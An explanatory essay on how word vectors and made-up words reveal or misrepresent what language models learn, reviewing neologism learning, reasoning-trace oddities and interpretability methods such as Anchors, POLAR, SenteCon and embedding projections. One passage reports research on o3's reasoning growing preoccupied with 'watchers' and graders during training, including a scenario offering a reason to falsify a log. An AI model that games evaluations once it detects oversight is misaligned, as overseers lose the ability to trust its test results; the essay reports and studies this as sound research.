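Some of the shortening might come from the phrase "Give me a … answer" rather than from "lack". Asking for a "detailed" answer shortened Gemma's answers slightly, from 778 words to 733. But asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences, so the phrase does not always have a large effect. The paper does not test a few hundred random nouns in the same phrase, which would show how unusual "lack" is.

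People would probably understand the request too. "Lack" means an absence, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and write less. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this on people. Some of their other examples are also easy to explain. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, which is not very surprising for a word of praise. It is harder to explain why "tiny" closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers.

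Hewitt and colleagues found "lack" by chance and reported it because it was surprising, so the example doesn't show how common such words are. It is also weak evidence that training on a task changes what words mean to a model. Hewitt and colleagues trained only the new word's vector, and the request for "a lack answer" did not contain the new word, so Gemma must have already responded to "lack" this way. Google had already fine-tuned both models for chat, and the experiment can't show whether the response came from that fine-tuning or from pretraining. The paper also doesn't report how close the vector for "lack" is to those for "short" or "brief", so the effect might have been predictable from the embedding.

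### How much a model's synonyms reveal

Many of the synonyms Gemma gave are close in meaning to the word whose vector the researchers copied at the start of training. The vector for short answers began as a copy of the vector for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The vector for overusing "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Training changed each vector enough to produce the new behaviour, apparently without removing the old word's associations.

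Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, included a control for this. They trained a new word for reckless advice about extreme sports in three larger chat models, starting from the vector for "thing". They then asked each model for the word's meaning or a synonym, collecting 90 one-word answers, and did the same with an untrained copy of "thing". These were the most common answers, with the number of times each occurred:

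| Model | Trained word | Untrained copy of "thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4) | object (77), item (8), entity (4) |
| Gemma-4-31B | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) | object (90) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) | object (58), entity (27), item (5) |

Only Qwen's answers had much to do with recklessness. Gemma's answers changed a lot but had no apparent connection to danger, and OLMo's mostly described "thing". Yet all three models could use the new word to judge advice. They were right at least 93% of the time when Africa and Holmes asked whether a piece of advice showed the trait, or which of two pieces showed more of it.

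OLMo shows especially clearly that a word's general meaning can differ from its meaning in a task. The trained vector still had a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80 with "thing", and the synonyms the model gave also suggested that the word meant "thing". Someone relying on either would have missed what the word did. The small difference between the vectors was enough for the frozen layers to distinguish reckless advice from safe advice.

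Africa and Holmes trained their words on direct questions about the trait as well as on requests for reckless answers. In a pilot study with smaller Qwen models, words trained only on requests like "Give me a … answer" failed the tests of recognition and consistency in 11 of 12 conditions. Hewitt and colleagues mainly used that kind of request. Their training may therefore have taught Gemma to produce a behaviour but not to recognise it, which would help explain the poor synonyms.

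Other results are more encouraging. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words in Mistral 7B, starting from the vector for "general". The model's synonyms for the word that produced child-friendly answers were "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". Its synonyms for the word that produced short answers included "brief" and "succinct", but also "momentary" and "fleeting", which describe short periods of time, not short texts.

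Mistral's descriptions of the child-friendly word sometimes contained invented words, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suggest that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, which appeared only in requests during training, never in answers. The invented words need not be names for concepts that English lacks.

### Does understanding AI require new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) introduced neologism learning to illustrate their argument, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, that people and AI systems have different concepts and that using English words for a model's concepts hides the difference. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents sentiment as they understand it. A new word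 would remind them that what the unit represents may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

They also point to chess, where researchers extracted strategies from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. People can evidently learn at least some concepts that come from machines. Short names would make such concepts easier to discuss and combine with others, as "fork" and "pin" do in chess.

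One could object that English can already describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions are clumsy, and ask readers to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good argument that single words are more convenient, but it doesn't show that English is inadequate for understanding.

The later experiments do little to show that either. All seven behaviours in the table of results came from plain English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible", which the researchers gave to a stronger model to generate the training answers. English therefore already had adequate descriptions of them. Park and colleagues compared their new words with the instructions behind their training data. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction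 did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

A behaviour with no everyday name provides a stronger case for new words. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word, "likely", on answers that a Gemini model was more likely to produce than a reference answer. Requests with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. But they did not test an English description, such as "an answer typical of Gemini", so the result doesn't show whether the new word works better than one.

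Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect machine concepts to grow less like human ones as models improve, because a system that surpasses people will rely on ideas that people don't yet have. Another objection is that the two will grow closer instead. The experiments with new words can't settle this, though they suggest that stronger models have less need for trained vectors. When the researchers defined a made-up word with ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%.

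Some researchers would prefer an exact account of a model's internal workings to a new vocabulary. The position paper argues in response that biologists have mapped every neural connection in a roundworm without gaining a meaningful understanding of the animal. But a new word can control a model's answers without anyone knowing why it works, and an exact account would at least avoid that weakness.

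New words would also be more useful if they combined as freely as ordinary ones. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes using them for skills that a model could combine without further training. Results so far are uneven. When Park and colleagues used both their words in one request, the answers closed 84.5% of the gap for length but only 23.4% for child-friendliness. When a request used two of Hewitt and colleagues' words, the answers closed 52% of the gap on average, and 76% after training with more varied phrasing.

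### Odd words in a model's written reasoning

Neologism learning doesn't change the model's existing words, but other kinds of training may change how a model uses them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which makes a piece of reasoning more likely if it leads to a correct result. If only the result is rewarded, training doesn't require the words in the reasoning to keep their usual meanings.

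The OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how word use in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model changed during part of its training. The researchers used five test scenarios, including one that gave the model a reason to falsify a log. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common as training went on. They also referred more and more often to something outside the scenario, such as a person or program that might be checking or grading the model's work. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. The model also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, in connection with almost anything related to safety or evaluation.

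This is better evidence than the "lack" example that training can change how a model uses ordinary words, because it compares the same model at different stages. But the change in meaning may be small. "Watchers" is a natural word for people who might be watching, and "scoreboard" is an understandable metaphor for a grading system. The model also reasoned more about oversight as training went on, so it would have used these words to refer to oversight more often even if their meanings had stayed the same. "Redwood" departs more clearly from standard usage, since it normally means a tree or a particular organisation.

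When a model starts using a word more often, that alone is not evidence that it understands the word differently. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI attributes habits of this kind to many small incentives in training. Those incentives explain why the words became more common, but give no reason to think their meaning had changed for the models.

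Other passages in o3's reasoning are much harder to read and repeat words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" many times in a row. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) gives six possible explanations, which could all be true to some extent. One is that the words have acquired new meanings that make the model's reasoning more efficient. Another is that the repetition is an accident of reinforcement learning, which makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including pointless repetition that happened to follow good reasoning. A third is that the words mean nothing but help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought.

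Removing the words would help distinguish the first two explanations. If the words carry part of the reasoning, performance should fall a lot, and if they are accidents, it should fall little or not at all. One reader of the post noted that the edited reasoning would be unlike anything the model normally writes, which could itself lower performance. Replacing "watchers" with "monitors" would be a gentler test. If the model's later reasoning and final answers stayed much the same, the two words would have similar task meanings in that setting. The analysis of o3 tracked what the words referred to but did not test their effect on the answers in this way.

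The repetitions and the shifts in meaning may have different causes. In a 2026 forum discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post about written reasoning, a researcher behind the o3 analysis reported that the extreme repetitions seemed to come almost entirely from later safety training. Before that stage, the reasoning contained words with shifted meanings but not the long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions". If so, the most bizarre passages reveal little about how words change when a model is trained only to get correct results.

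Participants disagreed about whether such shifts are typical. One argued that reasoning from Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and many other models is much closer to ordinary English, so the oddities may come from OpenAI's training process. The o3 researcher replied that other developers may have trained their models to keep their reasoning readable, which would hide any natural tendency to drift. Few developers publish enough detail about this part of their training to show which explanation is right.

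## When explanations built on word vectors can be trusted

People use word vectors to explain a model by listing a word's nearest neighbours, choosing replacement words for testing the model, measuring texts along an axis such as "good" to "bad", or translating the model's weights into words. Each method can describe a trained model accurately, but it can also present the general meaning of words as something the model learned. Whether an explanation can be trusted depends mostly on where the vectors came from and whether anyone compared the explanation with the model's output.

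### Neighbour lists and word maps

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain models after training, uses the term "vocabulary explanations" for accounts of how a model relates words to each other. To make one, a researcher computes the cosine between a chosen word's vector and every other vector in a table, then lists the closest words. To show many words at once, the researcher can reduce the vectors to two dimensions and plot them. A popular method, t-SNE, moves points around a flat map until words that were close in the original space are also close on the map.

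Most such work has examined pretrained embeddings, as Madsen and colleagues observe, although the same methods work on vectors taken after training. A reader could easily confuse the two in their survey, which uses an imaginary sentiment classifier as its running example and illustrates vocabulary explanations by plotting the words from the classifier's reviews. The caption makes clear that the plotted vectors are GloVe's, so the plot would look the same if the classifier sorted the reviews by genre, or if there were no classifier.

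A researcher can easily test whether neighbour lists reflect what a model learned by comparing the lists from two models that began with the same vectors but learned different tasks. If the lists are identical, they contain no information about either task. The models may still treat the words differently, because a classifier can separate "good" from "bad" without moving their vectors.

Lists made from a tuned model's vectors can be more informative. Madsen and colleagues suggest looking for separate clusters of positive and negative words, because a neutral word in either cluster may reveal a bias in the training data. But a transformer's input vectors may have barely changed during tuning, and clusters near its output may reflect the label of the whole review instead of the individual word. Closeness between vectors can also mislead in chat models, as the new word for reckless advice showed.

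Tests of these explanations often measure only whether they look sensible. In a word intrusion test, people try to pick out the one word that doesn't belong with five others that a method has grouped together. Madsen and colleagues review a study that replaced the people with a score based on distances between vectors. They object that the method had already used distance to group the five words, so the test was nearly circular. Even with human judges, a good result would show that the group makes sense to people, not that the model uses it.

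Pretrained neighbours are most useful for words that the fine-tuning data lacked, as the earlier results for inference and toxicity detection suggest.

### When a "similar" replacement is an opposite

Some explanations rely on the model's output and use word vectors only to choose replacement words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018) is a standard example. It describes an anchor as a locally "sufficient" condition, meaning a short list of words that fixes the model's prediction for a text, whatever the other words are.

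To test a candidate list A, the method keeps those words, changes some of the others, and records how often the label stays the same:

prec(A) = P[f(x̃) = f(x) | x̃ contains A]

Here x is the original text, x̃ is an altered version and f gives the model's label. The search starts with single words and adds more until the precision reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Among the lists that reach the threshold, it selects the one that occurs in the most texts.

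The software company Seldon includes Anchors in its Alibi Explain library, with three ways to replace the other words. The default replaces them with an "unknown word" token. The second option uses words with the same part of speech, favouring those most similar in an embedding space. The third uses suggestions from a masked language model. In an older worked example, Seldon measures similarity with GloVe vectors from a general-purpose language toolkit and uses the classifier only for predictions.

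An invented example shows what can go wrong. A classifier adds 1 for each of "good", "strong", "solid" and "powerful", subtracts 2 for "weak", ignores all other words, and labels any total above zero positive. The review "A good film with a strong cast" scores 2, so it is labeled positive. The candidate anchor is the single word "good".

- **Unknown-word tokens.** Removing "strong" leaves a score of 1, so every altered review is still positive. The precision is 1, and "good" is a sufficient anchor.
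- **Similar words.** Suppose the candidates for replacing "strong" are "solid", "weak" and "powerful", with cosines of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. If the method replaces "strong" half the time and chooses in proportion to the cosines, it picks "weak" in 0.7/2.0, or 35%, of replacements. Then 17.5% of the altered reviews mention a weak cast and score −1. The precision is only 0.825, so the method adds "strong" to the anchor.

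The classifier treats "solid" and "powerful" just like "strong", and it reacts to "weak" as it should. But a user who knew that the method swaps in similar words would conclude that the classifier depends on the exact word "strong" and that near-synonyms confuse it. The longer anchor is accurate for this set of replacements, but it is wrong to describe them all as similar, because "weak" means the opposite of "strong".

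Matching the part of speech does not prevent this, because opposites usually share one. Seldon's code ranks candidates by similarity and then keeps those with the same grammatical tag, and "weak" would pass both steps. A masked language model may well suggest "weak" too, since it fits the sentence as well as "strong" does. Unknown-word tokens avoid opposites, but they produce texts unlike those people write, and a model's response to such texts may not reflect its normal behaviour.

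An anchor depends on the replacements used for other words as well as on the model. For one negative film review, Seldon reports that the word "exercise" was almost enough to guarantee the label when unknown-word tokens replaced the rest, but that the anchor needed more words when similar words were used instead. Opposites among those similar words may not be the reason for the difference.

Opposites could do more harm in a method that searches for the most damaging change than in random sampling, which draws them only occasionally. HotFlip, which Madsen and colleagues also review, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would increase the model's error, and picks the one with the largest estimated increase. It is meant to find changes that fool a model without altering a text's meaning, so the word-level version only allows replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity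 of at least 0.8 with the original word's. If "bad" passes that limit as a replacement for "good", it is likely to be chosen, because few words would change a sentiment score more. The result would then look like a flaw in the classifier, even though the classifier had responded correctly.

The problem is much smaller for tasks in which opposites have the same effect. A classifier that separates film reviews from restaurant reviews should treat "strong cast" and "weak cast" the same way, so either adjective would be a fair replacement for the other. For sentiment, someone has to check the replacements or use a dictionary to exclude known antonyms.

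### Axes between opposites

One way to stop opposites from looking alike is to measure only how they differ. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, borrowed the idea from a psychological questionnaire in which people rate a concept on scales such as "cold" to "hot". For each pair of opposites p and q, they subtract one pretrained vector from the other to get an axis:

**a** = **w**ₚ − **w**_q

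They then describe every other word by its scores on 1,468 such axes, which are the numbers c₁ to c_N that satisfy

c₁**a**₁ + … + c_N**a**_N = **w**

as closely as possible.

With the earlier toy vectors, "good" is (1, 0.1) and "bad" is (1, −0.1), so the axis between them is (0, 0.2). On that axis, "good" scores 0.5, "bad" scores −0.5 and "superb", at (1, 0.12), scores 0.6. The axis separates "good" from "bad" even though their cosine similarity is 0.98.

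To test whether the axes made sense to people, Mathew and colleagues showed three annotators ten axes for each of 100 words, five axes with high scores and five chosen at random from the lower half. The annotators' top choice was one of the high-scoring axes for 88% of words, compared with 50% by chance. Their top five choices were exactly the five high-scoring axes for only 9% of words, though chance would give 0.5%.

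A word's scores can change when other word pairs are added to the list. There are far more axes than the 300 dimensions of the original vectors, so many different sets of scores describe the same word, and POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the list also contains "great" and "awful", and they have the same axis, (0, 0.2). POLAR then splits the score equally between the two axes, so the score of "good" on the "good–bad" axis drops from 0.5 to 0.25, even though neither the word nor the model has changed.

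An axis also reflects everything that distinguishes its two words in ordinary text, not just the contrast its name suggests. Mathew and colleagues trained a classifier on POLAR scores to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. Their analysis of individual predictions gave weight to axes such as "criminal–pastor" and "faithful–nihilistic", which they say fits human understanding. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the classifier did use these scores as its input. But a post about a church could score towards "pastor" just because of its topic, without any contrast between pastors and criminals affecting the prediction.

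In *SensePOLAR*, Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) extended the method to contextual vectors. They took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, such as "right" and "wrong" in the moral sense, and averaged BERT's vectors for each sense over example sentences. For a fine-tuned BERT, they built the axes from the tuned model's vectors. They then converted the vector of BERT's classification marker into scores on those axes and trained a new classification head on the scores, keeping the rest of BERT frozen.

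On SST-2, the film-review task, accuracy was 91.40% with the axes and 91.51% without them. The scores therefore preserve the information the label depends on, but this is weak evidence that the names of the axes are right. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so 1,763 random directions would almost certainly preserve that information too. The new head also makes this a slightly different classifier, which may not make every decision for the same reasons as the original. Accuracy fell more on tasks with less training data. On RTE, an inference task with 2,500 training examples, it fell from 63.2% to 59.9%.

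To explain the sentiment classifier, Engler and colleagues compared the average scores of positive and negative reviews. The axes that differed most linked negative reviews with "unpleasant" and "tasteless", as expected, but also with "sharp" rather than "dull" and "endemic" rather than "cosmopolitan". But critics often praise a comedy by calling it sharp. The classifier may have learned something odd about the word, or the axis may reflect the tone of the few WordNet sentences for each sense. A swap test could help decide between these explanations. If the classifier scores "a sharp comedy" as much more positive than "a dull comedy", "sharp–dull" is a misleading name for that axis.

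Word vectors can also show general associations directly. In pretrained BERT, "doctor" leans strongly towards "guilty" on the axis from "innocent" to "guilty". Engler and colleagues think this is because people write more about guilty doctors than innocent ones. Such associations describe the pretraining text, and the bias tests showed that they do not reliably predict what a trained model decides.

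### Category scores that no longer match their names

Lin and Morency (2023), in *SENTECON*, explain text with categories instead of axes. They start from LIWC, a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as family, anger, money and health. A traditional analysis counts how many of a text's words belong to each category. SenteCon instead works as follows:

1. A language model, MPNet, computes a vector for every word in a category.
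2. The average of those vectors represents the category.
3. MPNet computes a vector for a new sentence, and the cosine between that vector and each category's average becomes the sentence's score for the category.
4. A linear classifier predicts the label from the 52 category scores.

A variant called SenteCon+ replaces the single words in the first step with sentences from the task that contain them.

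For a comparison with human judgement, Lin and Morency took 100 lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, part of a dataset called MELD. Six people rated how strongly each line expressed each category. With pretrained MPNet, SenteCon's scores matched the ratings significantly better than word counts did. After the researchers fine-tuned MPNet on MELD, the scores matched significantly worse than word counts, while the classifiers became much more accurate:

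| | Word counts | SenteCon, pretrained MPNet | SenteCon, tuned MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with ratings, ten lines | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy, MELD sentiment | 49.5% | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy, film reviews (SST) | 67.8% | 86.5% | 93.4% |

The first row averages the correlations that Lin and Morency report for ten randomly chosen lines. Two of those lines have identical figures for the tuned models, possibly a printing error, so the averages are rough. For SenteCon+, the average falls from 0.36 to 0.11.

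The fall in agreement with human raters could mean that the explanation got worse, or that it correctly describes a changed model. Lin and Morency say the cause is not obvious. Agreement with people cannot settle the question, because it measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model. The raters judged what each line was about, whereas MPNet had learned to recognise which feeling it expressed, so a faithful explanation of the tuned model might well disagree with them.

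The linear classifier computes its prediction from the 52 scores, so its weights accurately show how the scores affect the label. The category names are harder to defend, because they come from the dictionary and fine-tuning may change what the scores measure. If fine-tuning stretches the space along the direction for sentiment, as in the earlier example with nouns and verbs, a line about an unhappy family could score low for "family" just because it is unhappy.

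High accuracy doesn't rule this out. On the film reviews, tuned SenteCon was exactly as accurate as tuned MPNet without the categories, and Lin and Morency conclude that it adds interpretability without reducing performance. But the classifier could be just as accurate if all 52 scores had become different mixtures of sentiment and little else. A reader who saw a large weight on "family" would then be wrong to conclude that the model used information about families.

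Most likely, the tuned version's scores are faithful to the model but their names are unreliable. Changing a sentence's topic and its tone separately would test this. If replacing "my sister" with "my boss" hardly changes the "family" score, but replacing "lovely" with "horrible" changes it a lot, then "family" is no longer an accurate name for that score.

Lin and Morency recommend SenteCon+ with pretrained MPNet when agreement with human judgement matters most, as in healthcare. The classifier's only inputs in that design are scores based on general meaning, so explanations based on general meaning reflect what the classifier uses. However, it is less accurate, scoring 88.0% on the film reviews compared with 93.2% with tuned MPNet.

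### Reading weights as words

The strongest case for explaining a tuned model with pretrained vectors comes from the model's weights. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses the same table of vectors for input and output. To choose the next token, it compares the running vector built up by its layers with the vectors in this table. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that if the running vector can be read as a list of tokens, so can the weights that act on it.

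For a weight vector **a**, the formula is

**â** = **a**E

where E is the embedding table, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each number in **â** is the dot product of **a** with one token's vector. The researcher sorts the tokens by this number and reads the top of the list. For a matrix W that determines how strongly tokens attend to each other, the corresponding formula is EᵀWE, which gives a score for every pair of tokens.

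Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three of GPT-2's 12 layers to classify IMDB film reviews, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and projected the differences. Many of the resulting lists contained words that express a verdict on a film, such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Sometimes these words appeared only after the researchers reversed the sign of the difference.

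The subtraction helps to get round the problem with opposites. Suppose training changes a weight vector from (2, 0) to (2, 0.4), and "cinema" has the vector (1.1, 0). Using the toy vectors for "good" and "bad", the scores are:

| | cinema | good | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | 2.20 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Change in weights | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

"Cinema" ranks first when words are ranked by the new weights, with "good" and "bad" close together below it. Ranking them by the change in the weights instead puts "good" and "bad" at opposite ends. The pretrained vectors already contained this contrast, and the change in the weights shows that training used it.

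The sentiment words appeared in the attention query, key and value weights, and in the first layer of each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. They did not appear in the attention output weights or in the second layer of the feed-forward block. Dar and colleagues call this curious, and note that these last two add information to the running vector, while the other four react to what is already there.

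One possible explanation is that the top layers still received their input from nine unchanged layers. They had to detect praise in the form that pretraining had given it, so the changes in the weights that read the input resembled pretrained word vectors. Their output only had to be useful to a new classification head, which predicts a label rather than a word. If this is right, pretrained vectors are a better guide to what a tuned model detects than to what it does with the result. The experiment didn't test training all 12 layers, which might make pretrained vectors a worse guide even to what the model detects.

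The evidence is also limited because the researchers judged randomly chosen examples by eye and don't report how many lists contained sentiment words. Any vector has a list of top tokens, so the shuffled-label control suggested earlier would be valuable here too. The formula also leaves out some of the model's steps, and Dar and colleagues accept that weights may do things that no list of words can capture.

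Their attempt to move a classifier between models also had mixed results. They used the two embedding tables to translate the internal vectors of a larger GPT-2 into those of the smaller one, then fed them to the three fine-tuned layers. In three of 11 attempts, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly without further training. In the other eight, accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The shared vocabulary evidently captures something real about both models, but not reliably.

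As described earlier, a 2026 finding was that a shared embedding table comes to resemble an output table. A projection in a model like GPT-2 may therefore be better at showing which tokens a weight helps to predict than which tokens it responds to, especially in the early layers. In models with two separate tables, the researcher has to choose one, and the choice may change the list of tokens. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the features that seemed unique to a chat model were artefacts of their method, so any explanation based on the difference between two models needs to be checked for similar artefacts.

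### Using the vectors to make the decision

Taking word vectors from the fine-tuned model helps avoid explanations that describe the wrong model, but it requires access to the model's weights, which companies often don't provide. SenteCon shows that it can also make the explanation harder to understand. Even then, the model may not use the distances between those vectors.

Halder, Krapac and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification*, removed that last doubt by building a classifier that decides by distance. They trained BERT on pairs of texts to minimise

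(y − cos(**u**, **v**))²

where **u** and **v** are the vectors of the two texts, and y is 1 if they have the same label and 0 if they don't. To classify a new text, the system finds the most similar training texts and takes a majority vote of their labels. The neighbours are then a faithful explanation by construction, since they determine the answer.

Similarity in this space can differ greatly from general similarity. One of the tasks is to identify what kind of answer a question asks for. "Which one of the Great Lakes is entirely within U.S. territory?" and "What arch can you see from the Place de la Concorde?" both ask for a location, so training moves them closer together. A model built to measure general similarity gave them a cosine similarity of only 0.28.

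Accuracy hardly suffered. These are the percentages of test texts that each system labelled correctly:

| Task | Vote of neighbours | Ordinary fine-tuned BERT | Frozen general-purpose vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question, 6 labels | 97.1 | 96.3 | 82.9 |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 93.1 | 92.9 | 87.2 |
| News topics, 4 labels | 93.7 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| Business reviews, 5 labels | 69.2 | 69.7 | 58.3 |

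The frozen vectors came from a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, with a new classification head on top. They worked fairly well for classifying film reviews and news but much worse for classifying questions by type, where the label has little to do with the topic.

Halder and colleagues also found signs that a model retains general meaning after this kind of training, even though the training only rewards putting texts with the same label together. They trained a model on six types of question, then used the neighbours' votes to sort questions into 50 finer types that were not used in training, such as cities and countries within locations. The votes were right 84.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a model trained on the 50 types. In another test, they left all world news out of the training data, then added it to the stored examples without retraining. Accuracy across the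 four news topics was 91.7%, compared with 93.6% after training on all four.

The neighbours can also expose labelling mistakes in the data. The system classified "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as asking for a number, but the official label was different. The question's neighbours included questions about a California gas tax and the fine for taking a dog to a beach, both labelled as asking for numbers, which suggests the official label is wrong.

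This remedy requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use. The system has to keep vectors for all its training texts, 650,000 for the business reviews, though it still classified a text in 10 milliseconds or less on average. For those reviews, the best results came from a vote of 95 neighbours, which is a lot to read as an explanation. The list of neighbours also shows which texts decided the label but not which words made them similar. To find out whether "dull" mattered, a user still has to change the word and classify the text again.

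### Checking a claim against the output

A swap test works for any model that accepts text, wherever the claim of similarity came from. If a neighbour list suggests that a classifier treats ten words like "good", a researcher can replace "good" with each of them in 50 sentences. That takes 550 queries, including the original sentences, which is trivial for a small classifier but may be slow or expensive for a large chat model. Most of the work is finding sentences that all the words fit. Testing every pair in a large vocabulary would be impractical, so vectors remain useful for suggesting which pairs to test.

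*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a researcher can learn from output alone. The researchers tried to work out what a classifier's labels mean when it returns only a label for each text, with no probability or documentation. A language model writes sentences around words from WordNet, and the classifier labels them. The method selects sentences that keep their label through many paraphrases, are typical of that label, and differ from sentences with other labels. A language model then proposes short descriptions of what these sentences have in common, and another model checks whether the sentences imply each description.

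Five classifiers gave the intended label to new sentences generated from the results 92% of the time on average. For an emotion classifier, the descriptions were close to the real label names, such as "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. For a five-level sentiment classifier, the descriptions were "theft, fraud" for "very negative" and "conventional, tradition" for "neutral". For a spam filter, the description of the label for legitimate messages was "brightness, cleanliness".

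The 92% applies to the sentences, not to their descriptions. Sentences about theft may well get the lowest rating, but that does not show that the label stands for theft. General meaning can influence the descriptions even though the investigators never see the classifier's vectors. WordNet and a language model determine which sentences they try, a separate model's vectors help determine which ones count as typical, and a language model names the result. A direct test would be to give the classifier sentences such as "This is a wonderful film about a theft". If it rates them highly, "theft" describes some of the examples and not the label.

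Du and colleagues also examined an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face. They concluded that its two labels meant negative and positive, because sentences such as "The company's new policy is quite nasty to employees" received one label and cheerful sentences received the other. The conclusion is plausible, but there was no official answer to compare it with.

The table lists what each kind of explanation supports without further checks, and what would have to be tested before using it to explain a model's decisions.

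| Explanation | What it supports | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in pretrained vectors | How people use the words in general text | Whether swapping the words changes the output |
| Neighbours in tuned vectors | Which words are close in one layer after training | Whether the output depends on that closeness |
| Anchors with similar-word replacements | Which words fix the label under those replacements | Whether the replacements include opposites |
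| POLAR and SensePOLAR axes | Where a word or text lies between two sets of examples | Whether the axis measures what its name suggests |
| SenteCon with a tuned model | How much each category score affects the label | Whether each score still tracks its category |
| Projected changes in weights | Which words' vectors the changes resemble | Whether the words disappear with shuffled labels |
| Vote of task-trained neighbours | Which training texts decided the label | Which words made the texts similar |
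| Label Forensics | Examples of texts that receive a label | Whether the description holds for new texts |
| Swap test | The effect of a word in the sentences tested | Whether the effect is the same in other sentences |
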